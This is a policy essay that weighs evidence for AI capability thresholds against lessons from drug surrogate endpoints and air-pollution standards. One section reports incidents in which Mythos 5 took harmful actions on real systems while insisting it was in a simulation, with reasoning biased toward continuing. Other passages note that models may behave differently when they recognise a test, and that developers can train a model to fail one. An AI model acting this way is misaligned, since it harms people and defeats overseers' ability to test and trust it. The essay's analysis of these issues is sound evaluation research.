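METR's time horizon is a common indicator for thresholds on automated AI research. METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks, estimates how long each takes a human expert, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any two-hour job. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most real work depends on context and other people. Models do substantially worse when their work is scored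 on its overall quality.

METR has also tried to measure productivity directly. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects, according to an abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

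That slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

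A trial needs people who will work without AI, and they will become harder to find as models improve and get closer to a threshold for automated research. A regulator who wants evidence from such a trial should fund it early and assign the tasks, so that participants can't hold any back.

Other sources of evidence have different biases. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made people three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both estimates can be right if people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Separately, METR (2026) analysed the coding transcripts of seven of its staff and estimated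 that AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. The analyst treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

Counting code is easier than running a trial, but the count must then be converted into an estimate of research output. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a standard economic model to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code to do the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as much, a figure that Kwa takes from METR's first trial and calls sketchy, the factor would be about 2.1. Both estimates are for a researcher's output,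 whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall rate of AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

Faster coding can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but code review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output.

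These methods give speedups ranging from about 1.04 times for the new recruits in METR's second trial to 13 times for one member of METR's staff, a wider range than we would expect if they all measured the same thing. Some of the spread comes from differences in the people and tasks studied, but the estimates vary too much to show whether AI has doubled the pace of research. A long time horizon can't show that either, because it measures success on self-contained tasks.

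### Training compute

Training a model with more compute generally makes it more capable if everything else stays the same, but algorithms keep improving. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. After two such years, a developer could match the abilities of an older 10^25-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations (10^25 ÷ 9), far below the EU's threshold. The largest training runs would also have grown ninefold, so a new model trained with 10^25 operations would be further behind the leaders. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more small but capable models and catch more models that are nowhere near the most advanced.

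Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses during a task. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at its ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit. Two users of the same model can therefore get quite different abilities from it, depending on how much computing power they use.

A model can also improve after it has crossed a compute threshold. The later version of Mythos Preview solved a range that the earlier one could not, but a rule based only on whether a model has passed 10^25 operations would trigger no new warning. Regulators can reasonably use compute to choose which models to examine, but they need other tests to find out what those models can do.

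### When a test is too easy

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable for this reason. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The interval was this wide because METR did not have enough tasks that were too hard for the model.

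AISI's shorter cyber tasks have the same problem. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Whether saturation matters depends on the threshold. An interval of 5 to 66 hours shows that a model has passed a two-hour threshold, but not whether it has passed a 40-hour one. Before adopting a test, a drafter should check that it includes many tasks well above the rule's threshold.

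### When testers don't bring out full ability

Weak elicitation is testing that fails to bring out everything a model can do. AISI sometimes accepts this on purpose. On its shorter cyber tasks, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates their ability. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

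Scores also depend on how much help the model gets. In *AgentCyberRange*, more concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.71% to 46.34%. Which score is more relevant depends on how much an attacker would already know. A low score is reassuring only if testers report the budget, tools and hints they gave the model and can show that more of these would not have helped much.

Stronger elicitation can itself be risky. AISI gave its agents open internet access and switched off misuse filters to see their full ability. Those choices helped make the July incident possible.

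### When models misjudge whether they are in a test

In Anthropic's incidents, models on the real internet behaved badly while claiming to be in a simulation. Testers usually worry instead that a model will behave better because it has recognised a test. The models had been told they had no internet access, but Mythos 5 maintained that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence against this. When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger signs that the setting was real, it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual pieces of that evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

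Anthropic first said the incidents happened because its models believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate therefore doesn't measure how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a test.

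Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the problem was. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain. A threshold for model behavior should therefore draw on monitoring of real use as well as tests.

### What the questions leave out

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The model found no questions about loss-of-control capabilities, including evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research. It found 31 about offensive cyber ability and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It classified more than 100,000 as tests of hallucination,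 which is stating false information as fact, largely because any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination.

The choice of benchmarks helps explain the zeros. The six in the sample test general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and truthfulness. The researchers listed a biology test from SecureBio among the benchmarks that leading companies use, but did not include it in the six. Prandi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential, tests from groups such as METR and Apollo. Their study is good evidence that a developer can't use these general benchmarks to show that it has tested for loss of control, but it is not evidence that nobody runs such tests.

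The sorting may also have missed some questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the AI model mostly agreed with them. But even if 100 of the 194,955 questions had been about evading oversight, the sample would probably have included none of them. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model could recognise such questions.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 reviewers assessed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They examined what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the claims made from the results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a statistical way to check for convergent and discriminant validity. Evidence of both lets testers predict more confidently how a model will do on new, related tasks. But the check requires several tests of the same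 ability, and the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied contain no questions on evading oversight.

### Claims that each measure can support

| Measure | Supports the claim that | Does not support the claim that |
|---|---|---|
| Biology exams | The model has knowledge relevant to laboratory work | Novices with the model will succeed in a laboratory |
| The 2025 laboratory trial | Mid-2025 models probably did not raise novices' success on a typical task more than 2.6-fold | Those models gave no help, or newer models give no more |
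| Undefended cyber ranges | The model can take over a weakly defended network once inside | The model can beat active defenders, or will leave outsiders alone |
| Counts of real cyber incidents | Some attackers use AI, and some models can break into real systems | Few reports mean few attacks |
| Time horizons | The model can complete about half of self-contained software tasks of a given length | The model speeds up AI research by a given factor |
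| Developer trials and surveys | AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025 | AI has, or has not, doubled the pace of AI research |
| Amount of code produced | Developers are producing more code | Research is advancing at the same rate |
| Training compute | The model is worth examining | The model has a particular dangerous ability, or a smaller model lacks it |
| General benchmarks | The model has broad knowledge and reasoning ability | The model lacks loss-of-control capabilities |

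## What drug regulation learned from biomarkers

Drug regulators have long had to act on test results because the outcomes they care about are too rare or too slow to wait for. They often accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Researchers can later count the deaths, so they know which surrogates worked and which led to harm.

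Depending on the disease and the definition, 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024). Surrogates can make trials much shorter. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to either die or have their cancer return, according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022). A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time. But smaller, shorter trials also collect less evidence about side effects.

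### The CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Researchers had found that frequent extra beats were associated with a fourfold higher death rate. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats very effectively. Regulators had approved the first two for serious rhythm disorders, and doctors began giving them to heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms. More than a quarter of a million Americans a year took them after a heart attack, according to *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012).

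Earlier trials had not shown that drugs to suppress extra heartbeats prevented deaths, but DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, recall a widespread belief that they must do so. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to test that belief. Investigators first gave the drugs to every patient and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned each remaining patient to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. Because everyone in the comparison had already responded well by the surrogate measure, the design should have favoured the drugs.

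The CAST investigators planned to test only for a benefit. An independent monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning boundary for harm, which it did not expect to need. In September 1988, the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. It chose not to learn which group was taking the drugs because so few people had died. By April 1989, the drug group had 33 deaths or cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeats and the placebo group had 9 (CAST Investigators, *Preliminary report*, 1989). The board stopped encainide and flecainide when only about 15% of the events it expected had occurred.

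The final results appeared in 1991, after an average of 10 months of follow-up:

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from another heart problem | 17 | 5 |
| Death from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Resuscitated after cardiac arrest | 7 | 1 |
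| Deaths | 56 (7.4%) | 25 (3.4%) |

Summaries such as Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) give the deaths as 63 and 26, but those totals include the eight patients whom doctors resuscitated. The drugs more than doubled the number of deaths whether or not those patients are counted. If 250,000 patients outside the trial had faced the same added risk of about four percentage points, the drugs would have killed about 10,000 of them. That is only a rough illustration, since those patients may have differed from the ones in the trial.

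The investigators continued testing moricizine, which works differently, and this time included a placebo group in the first two weeks of treatment, when 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died. The original design could not have revealed this difference because everyone had taken a drug during the opening phase.

People with extra heartbeats were more likely to die, but suppressing the beats with these drugs did not protect them. Fleming and his colleague DeMets later concluded that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being a valid substitute for it.

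### Correlation across patients and across trials

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. If a trial shows that a treatment has no effect on a surrogate, that should be valid evidence that it has no effect on the true outcome, and an effect on one should likewise imply an effect on the other. Prentice turned this into two working criteria:

1. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
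2. Once we know how a patient's surrogate has changed over time, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about their risk. In symbols, risk(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = risk(outcome | surrogate).

Extra heartbeats met the first criterion but not the second, because patients taking encainide or flecainide were in more danger than patients with equally steady heartbeats who took neither drug. Prentice also had to exclude cases where a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

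The second criterion is very hard to establish, because researchers would have to know every way a treatment affects patients. Buyse and colleagues consider Prentice's criteria conceptually important but write that they have not led to convincing claims that a surrogate works. Statisticians now often check two correlations instead. The patient-level correlation shows whether people with better surrogate readings do better, and the trial-level correlation shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers can estimate the trial-level correlation only by comparing many randomised trials.

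A surrogate can track survival closely across patients and still fail completely to predict a drug's effect on survival. Suppose five untreated patients have biomarker readings of 10, 30, 20, 40 and 50, and live for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years respectively. The correlation is 0.90, and the best-fitting line adds 0.09 years of life for each extra point. Four companies then test drugs on similar groups. Within each group, the drug raises every patient's reading by the same amount and changes every patient's survival by the same amount, so the correlation is still 0.90.

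| Drug | Rise in biomarker | Predicted change in survival | Actual change in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | +0.9 years | −0.5 years |
| B | 10 points | +0.9 years | +0.5 years |
| C | 30 points | +2.7 years | −0.5 years |
| D | 30 points | +2.7 years | +0.5 years |

Across the four trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on the biomarker and its effect on survival is zero. Drugs that raise the reading by 30 points improve survival no more, on average, than those that raise it by 10. A regulator therefore can't use the biomarker to judge whether drug C or drug D improves survival more, although a doctor can use it to estimate how long an untreated patient will live.

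A similar thing happens in breast cancer. When patients receive drugs before surgery, surgeons sometimes find no cancer left in the tissue they remove, which is called a pathological complete response. Researchers pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients and found that people with a complete response had less than half the rate of later relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But differences between treatments in how often they produced this response explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse or death (R² = 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25). Recurrence was a much better surrogate for death in trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00).

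The Normal Hematocrit Trial, an experiment in patients with kidney failure, shows how misleading the patient-level figure can be. These patients often have too few red blood cells, and the drug Epogen raises the count. In the trial, each 10-point rise in the red-cell percentage went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised the percentage by almost 10 points more than the standard dose did. Doctors might therefore have expected at least 25% fewer deaths, as Thomas Fleming explained in a talk summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Fleming and Powers report that the high dose instead increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, probably in part by causing blood clots.

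### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Fleming and DeMets drew these failures in 1996 as a set of diagrams, with arrows running from the disease to the patient's outcome. Each diagram puts the biomarker or the treatment in a different place:

1. **The biomarker is not on the path from disease to outcome.** Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have a low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. A drug that raises the count late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the count and the risk.
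2. **The disease does harm by several paths, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the biomarker.** The treatment then looks better than it is. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one vaccine produced more of two leading antibodies than its rival but prevented only 58% of cases, compared with 85%. The rival probably triggered other immune responses that researchers were not using as biomarkers.
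3. **The treatment works by a path that bypasses the biomarker.** It then looks worse than it is. Interferon reduced serious infections by 70% in people with a rare immune disorder but had no detectable effect on how well their cells killed bacteria. Researchers had considered using bacterial killing as the trial's main endpoint.
4. **The treatment affects the outcome in some way that has nothing to do with the disease.** This probably explains the CAST deaths.

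Even when a biomarker lies on the causal path to the outcome, researchers may not know how much a drug must change it, or for how long. The clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored blood flow in more patients than an older drug did after 60 and 90 minutes. But in a trial of 15,000 people, 7.43% of those on reteplase died within 30 days, against 7.22% of those on the older drug. Researchers later noticed in the blood-flow data that reteplase had restored flow in fewer patients at 30 minutes.

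### Three legal grades

Under American law, how a drug company can use a surrogate endpoint depends on how good the evidence for it is. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* quotes the statute's two grades. A surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval, while one only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, which requires the company to check the benefit later. The FDA calls the first kind validated and adds a third grade, the candidate surrogate, which researchers are still evaluating. A company can explore a candidate in early studies but can't use it to get a drug approved.

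Lower blood pressure is a validated surrogate for fewer strokes. Pathological complete response has the middle grade, despite its R² of 0.03. Buyse and colleagues call the FDA's position ambiguous, because nobody has shown that the surrogate works at the trial level, but defensible as medical practice. The FDA still requires evidence of long-term benefit before it grants full approval, and the middle grade would be hard to justify without that requirement.

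### Approving first and confirming later

Accelerated approval grew out of the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying waiting for trials to finish. It is open only to drugs for serious conditions. Karas, in *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, notes that the system has been compared to a social compromise, in which patients get a drug sooner and its maker promises to run confirmatory trials.

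Companies have often been slow to complete the confirmatory trials they promised. The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, and half of these were converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026). In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion dates. A company has little reason to hurry when it is already selling its drug, and patients who can get the drug from a pharmacy gain little by joining a trial that might give them a placebo. METR had a similar problem when software developers declined to work without AI.

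Congress responded in late 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it approves a drug, and to withdraw approval faster. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. Under draft guidance, a trial counts as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients and is making progress. The FDA also said in late 2024 that it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible, as RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports.

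FDA policy is still changing. Clinical Leader (2026) noted in May that the agency had not finalised its main guidance on accelerated approval. In June, the FDA issued a separate draft that called outcomes patients experience "preferred when feasible" and surrogates an alternative. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes this as a possible shift against surrogates. Confirmatory trials also continue to find harms. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the cancer drug Tazverik lost its approved uses in June 2026 after one such trial led to a safety warning.

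### Amyloid and HIV

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and the drug aducanumab removes them. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. The drug reduced amyloid in both trials. Fuller data showed that patients on a high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit.

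The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through the accelerated pathway, on the grounds that reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the agency's outside advisers resigned. Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that a congressional investigation later raised the possibility that the FDA had used the pathway to get around weak evidence of benefit. Several people they interviewed about the pathway said it was a bad sign when a drug used it as a "salvage option." Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so the trial never settled the dispute.

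The FDA gave another amyloid drug, lecanemab, accelerated approval in January 2023, after its makers had completed a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. The FDA granted full approval that July. Doctors still argue about whether patients would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Removing amyloid was associated with slower decline in this trial, but no one could have learned from the amyloid scans alone how small the benefit would be. Lecanemab's result also doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

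Biomarkers have worked better for HIV. Researchers can measure viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, and the virus causes the disease. The Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010) names viral load as one of two notable successes, along with blood pressure. Accelerated approval brought HIV drugs to patients early.

Even here, the surrogate supports only certain claims. In the 2011 talk, Fleming judged that keeping the virus undetectable for a year was probably a "pretty reliable" sign of fewer AIDS illnesses and deaths in people whose CD4 counts had fallen below 150. Fleming and Powers rated large, lasting reductions in viral load "reasonably likely" for some treatments, but gave the CD4 count itself the lowest grade. Both are blood tests on the same patients and are related to how sick they become. The main difference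 is that viral load is much closer to the cause.

### Context of use and bridging studies

A surrogate can work for one drug and fail for another, so regulators evaluate it for a context of use, meaning a particular measurement, in particular patients, for a particular decision. In Prentice's example, researchers could use how much people smoke afterwards to judge a programme that teaches them not to smoke, but not to judge a pill against lung cancer, since the pill might work without changing anyone's smoking habits.

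Blood pressure shows how much evidence it takes to justify using a biomarker across a wide context. In 2005, FDA advisers saw analyses of randomised trials with about 500,000 patients in total. Researchers had examined each class of drug separately, in case one had side effects that the others lacked. Reductions in blood pressure predicted reductions in strokes very well, in deaths less well, and in heart failure poorly. In one large trial, patients taking an alpha blocker had twice the risk of heart failure of those taking a diuretic, although both drugs lower blood pressure.

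Extending a surrogate to a new kind of drug is risky. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and deaths, so researchers had reason to trust cholesterol as a surrogate. They then tested a new drug, torcetrapib, by adding it to a statin. Patients who took both drugs had better cholesterol readings than patients who took the statin alone, but more of them died, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol tests don't measure.

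Fleming calls this kind of extension "bridging". Regulators also use the word for the more modest task of showing that a new test can replace an old one. In a bridging study, a laboratory runs both tests on the same samples and works out which reading on the new test corresponds to each reading on the old. The study needs plenty of samples near the level at which doctors or regulators will act, because two tests can agree on average and still disagree there. Even a perfect match shows only that the new test measures what the old one did, so if the old test was a poor surrogate, the new one will be too.

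The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a preliminary roadmap from July 2026, makes 42 recommendations on such problems. It suggests planning bridging studies before a test changes and keeping two questions separate: whether the test measures the biomarker accurately, and whether the biomarker is fit for the decision. It also recommends that the amount of evidence required depend on how much uncertainty a proposed use leaves, not just on the type of biomarker. A context of use has to be specific enough to guide a decision, but if it is too narrow, companies will have to start again for every drug.

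An AI regulator could write a context of use for a biology exam as follows:

> Scores on this exam may be used to decide which general-purpose models need a laboratory trial with novices, but not to show that a change to a model has made it safe.

### What carries over to AI

The two sentences in that example correspond to the two kinds of correlation, with models in place of patients and changes to a model in place of drugs. Fleming and Powers accept that correlation across patients is enough for diagnosis. By the same reasoning, if models with higher exam scores tend to give novices more help, a regulator can use the exam to choose models for closer study. But if a developer removes virology papers from a model's training data and the score falls, the developer needs evidence that such changes also reduce what novices achieve in the laboratory before claiming that the danger has fallen.

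Fleming and DeMets's diagrams suggest two ways an exam score could mislead. The developer might have removed the model's knowledge of viruses but left its skill at diagnosing failed experiments, which could help a novice just as much. A developer might also reduce misuse by monitoring accounts and banning suspicious users, without changing any exam score.

Testing this properly would be expensive. A trial-level analysis would need many pairs of models, one with a safety change and one without, and a laboratory trial for each pair. When few people succeed unaided, a trial needs 250 novices per group, so 12 pairs would take 6,000 novices. The breast cancer analysis also had 12 trials, with about twice as many people, and critics still thought that was too few. There are also few leading models to study, and those from one company often share data and methods, so they provide less independent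 evidence than the same number of patients would.

Any relationship researchers did establish might not last. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until tumours grew was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98. After better follow-up treatments became available, a larger analysis put the R² at 0.46. AI models, the tools around them and the defences against them change much faster than cancer treatment does.

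Acting on a good test's results can also make the test look bad. Buyse and colleagues point out that doctors may give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours have not disappeared. If the treatment works, those patients may live as long as the others, and the link between tumour disappearance and survival can vanish even if tumour disappearance was a perfect surrogate. Similarly, if developers put strong safeguards on every model with a high score, those models may cause no more harm than the rest. A critic could then wrongly conclude that the test never measured anything dangerous.

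The comparison between drug and AI regulation is weakest on confirmation. Accelerated approval is tolerable because researchers will later count how many patients benefit, and the FDA refuses it when nobody can do that. No such count is available for the most serious AI thresholds. Lawmakers could still model provisional AI rules on the legal grades for biomarkers, but the confirmatory study would have to be something like a laboratory trial with novices.

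The burden of proof also differs between drugs and AI. A drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it works, so regulators who distrust a surrogate can wait for better evidence. Most AI models go on sale unless they cross a threshold, so a regulator who drops a doubtful test without replacing it loosens the rules. Strict standards like the FDA's therefore make most sense when a developer uses a low score to justify a release.

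Finally, AI developers have more control over their test results than drug companies do. A drug company can search for molecules that improve a biomarker, but those molecules still have to act through the patient's body. An AI developer can train a model directly to fail a test, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Neither failure appears in Fleming and DeMets's diagrams, because a tumour does not change its behaviour when someone measures it.

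## What environmental regulation learned from disputed limits

Drug regulators can eventually count deaths, but air pollution regulators rarely can. Nobody can randomly assign people to breathe dirtier air for thirty years, and a doctor treating a heart attack can't tell whether soot caused it. American regulators have nonetheless set binding limits on airborne particles since 1971, even as scientists disagreed about how much harm low levels do. They have changed what they measure twice and the permitted amount several times, all under the same statutory goal. In 1958, by contrast, Congress wrote one theory of cancer into food law and later had to exempt pesticides from that rule.

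### The four parts of an air quality standard

The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the Administrator, who heads the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to set limits on common outdoor pollutants but does not specify the numbers. Each limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA first publishes a review of the science on a pollutant and then bases the limit on that review, as the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) explains. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules.

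Every standard has four parts. For the annual limit on fine particles, they are:

- **Indicator:** the mass of particles less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5) in a cubic metre of air.
- **Averaging time:** one year.
- **Form:** the statistic that EPA compares with the limit, which is the average of three consecutive yearly means.
- **Level:** 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

A monitor with yearly means of 8.2, 9.9 and 8.6 µg/m³ averages 8.9 and meets the annual standard despite one bad year, while one with 8.6, 9.4 and 9.3 averages 9.1 and fails. The separate 24-hour limit of 35 µg/m³ applies to the 98th percentile of each year's daily readings, also averaged over three years. With a reading for every day, that is the eighth-highest, so seven very smoky days a year do not breach the limit. EPA could loosen a standard considerably by changing its form, the statistic compared with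 the limit, without changing the level. Many AI thresholds specify a test and a score but no form, so it is unclear whether a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has crossed the threshold.

In 1977 Congress required EPA to complete a "thorough review" of the science and the standards every five years, with recommendations from an independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The Administrator can reject the panel's advice but must explain why. EPA has often missed this deadline. Ten years passed between its 1987 and 1997 particle standards, and it issued the 1997 standards only after the American Lung Association sued.

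### From total dust to fine particles

The main particle limits, in µg/m³, have changed as follows:

| Year | Indicator | Annual level | 24-hour level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Total suspended particles | 75 | 260 |
| 1987 | PM10 (up to 10 micrometres) | 50 | 150 |
| 1997 | PM2.5 | 15 | 65 |
| 2006 | PM2.5 | 15 | 35 |
| 2013 | PM2.5 | 12 | 35 |
| 2024 | PM2.5 | 9 | 35 |

The levels for different indicators are not directly comparable, because each indicator covers a different range of particles.

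The first samplers collected particles as large as 25 to 45 micrometres. Large particles weigh far more than small ones, so they could dominate the reading even though the nose and throat trap most of them. A city could lower its reading by controlling road dust without doing much to protect people's lungs. In Messick's terms, something irrelevant was affecting the scores. In 1987 EPA switched to PM10, which covers particles small enough to get past the throat.

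The case for limiting PM2.5 came largely from studies that followed people in different cities. The best known, the 1993 Harvard Six Cities study, tracked 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Critics objected that the cities might differ in other ways and demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised participants to keep confidential. EPA set its PM2.5 limits in 1997 anyway. The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, then got access to the data and largely confirmed the findings in 2000. EPA had acted before the dispute was over, but in a way that let an outside group check the evidence afterwards.

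EPA also tried to use PM10 to control coarse particles, those between 2.5 and 10 micrometres. The D.C. Circuit threw out that part of the 1997 rules because PM10 includes fine particles as well, so the amount of coarse particles allowed would have depended on the amount of fine ones. Under an annual PM10 limit of 50 µg/m³, a place with 10 µg/m³ of fine particles could have 40 of coarse ones, while a place with 25 of fine particles could have only 25. The older 24-hour PM10 limit stayed in force.

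PM2.5 is still only a proxy. It measures the weight of particles regardless of what they are made of, and the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* points out that their composition and potential effects vary across the country. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) also describes concerns that a common type of monitor reads too high, which matters most in counties close to the limit. States can ask EPA to exclude biased readings.

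### How 12 became 9

In 2020 EPA reviewed its annual limit on fine particles (PM2.5), which was 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Its scientific advisers were split. Some thought the link between fine particles and death was still too uncertain to justify a stricter limit, while others pointed to studies that found a link in places already below 12. The Administrator averaged the mean pollution levels reported in the main studies, which gave 13.5, and kept the limit because it was already below that.

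Four years later a new Administrator used the lowest of the study averages, 9.3, and set the limit just under it, at 9. Some of the evidence was new, including the study that reported 9.3, and newer studies accounted better for other causes of death. All the advisers now agreed that 12 was too high, with a majority favouring 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. Most of the panel had changed since 2020, but one of the two members who stayed had also switched from supporting 12 to supporting a lower limit.

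Much of the change still came from replacing an average with a minimum. Neither statistic marks where harm begins. A study's average pollution level is roughly where it has the most data, so researchers are most confident of its results there. Setting the limit just below the lowest average also has no obvious stopping point. National average PM2.5 fell by 43%, to 7.6, in the first two decades of this century, and future studies will include people who breathed that cleaner air. If those studies still find a link with deaths, the same method will produce a lower limit.

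Industry groups argued that EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10. EPA had written that a limit up to 15–18% above the study averages (10.7 to 11.0) would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. The Administrator set it at 9 to protect people who live where pollution is worst. The D.C. Circuit asked whether EPA had considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice, and accepted the decision without holding that 9 was the only reasonable answer.

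Under President Trump, EPA first said it would write a replacement for its own 2024 rule on fine particulate matter, then asked the court in November 2025 to strike the rule down. The court refused on 26 June 2026. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request as a way to avoid the normal procedure for repealing a rule. To weaken the limit, EPA would have to propose a new one, take public comments and defend it with evidence.

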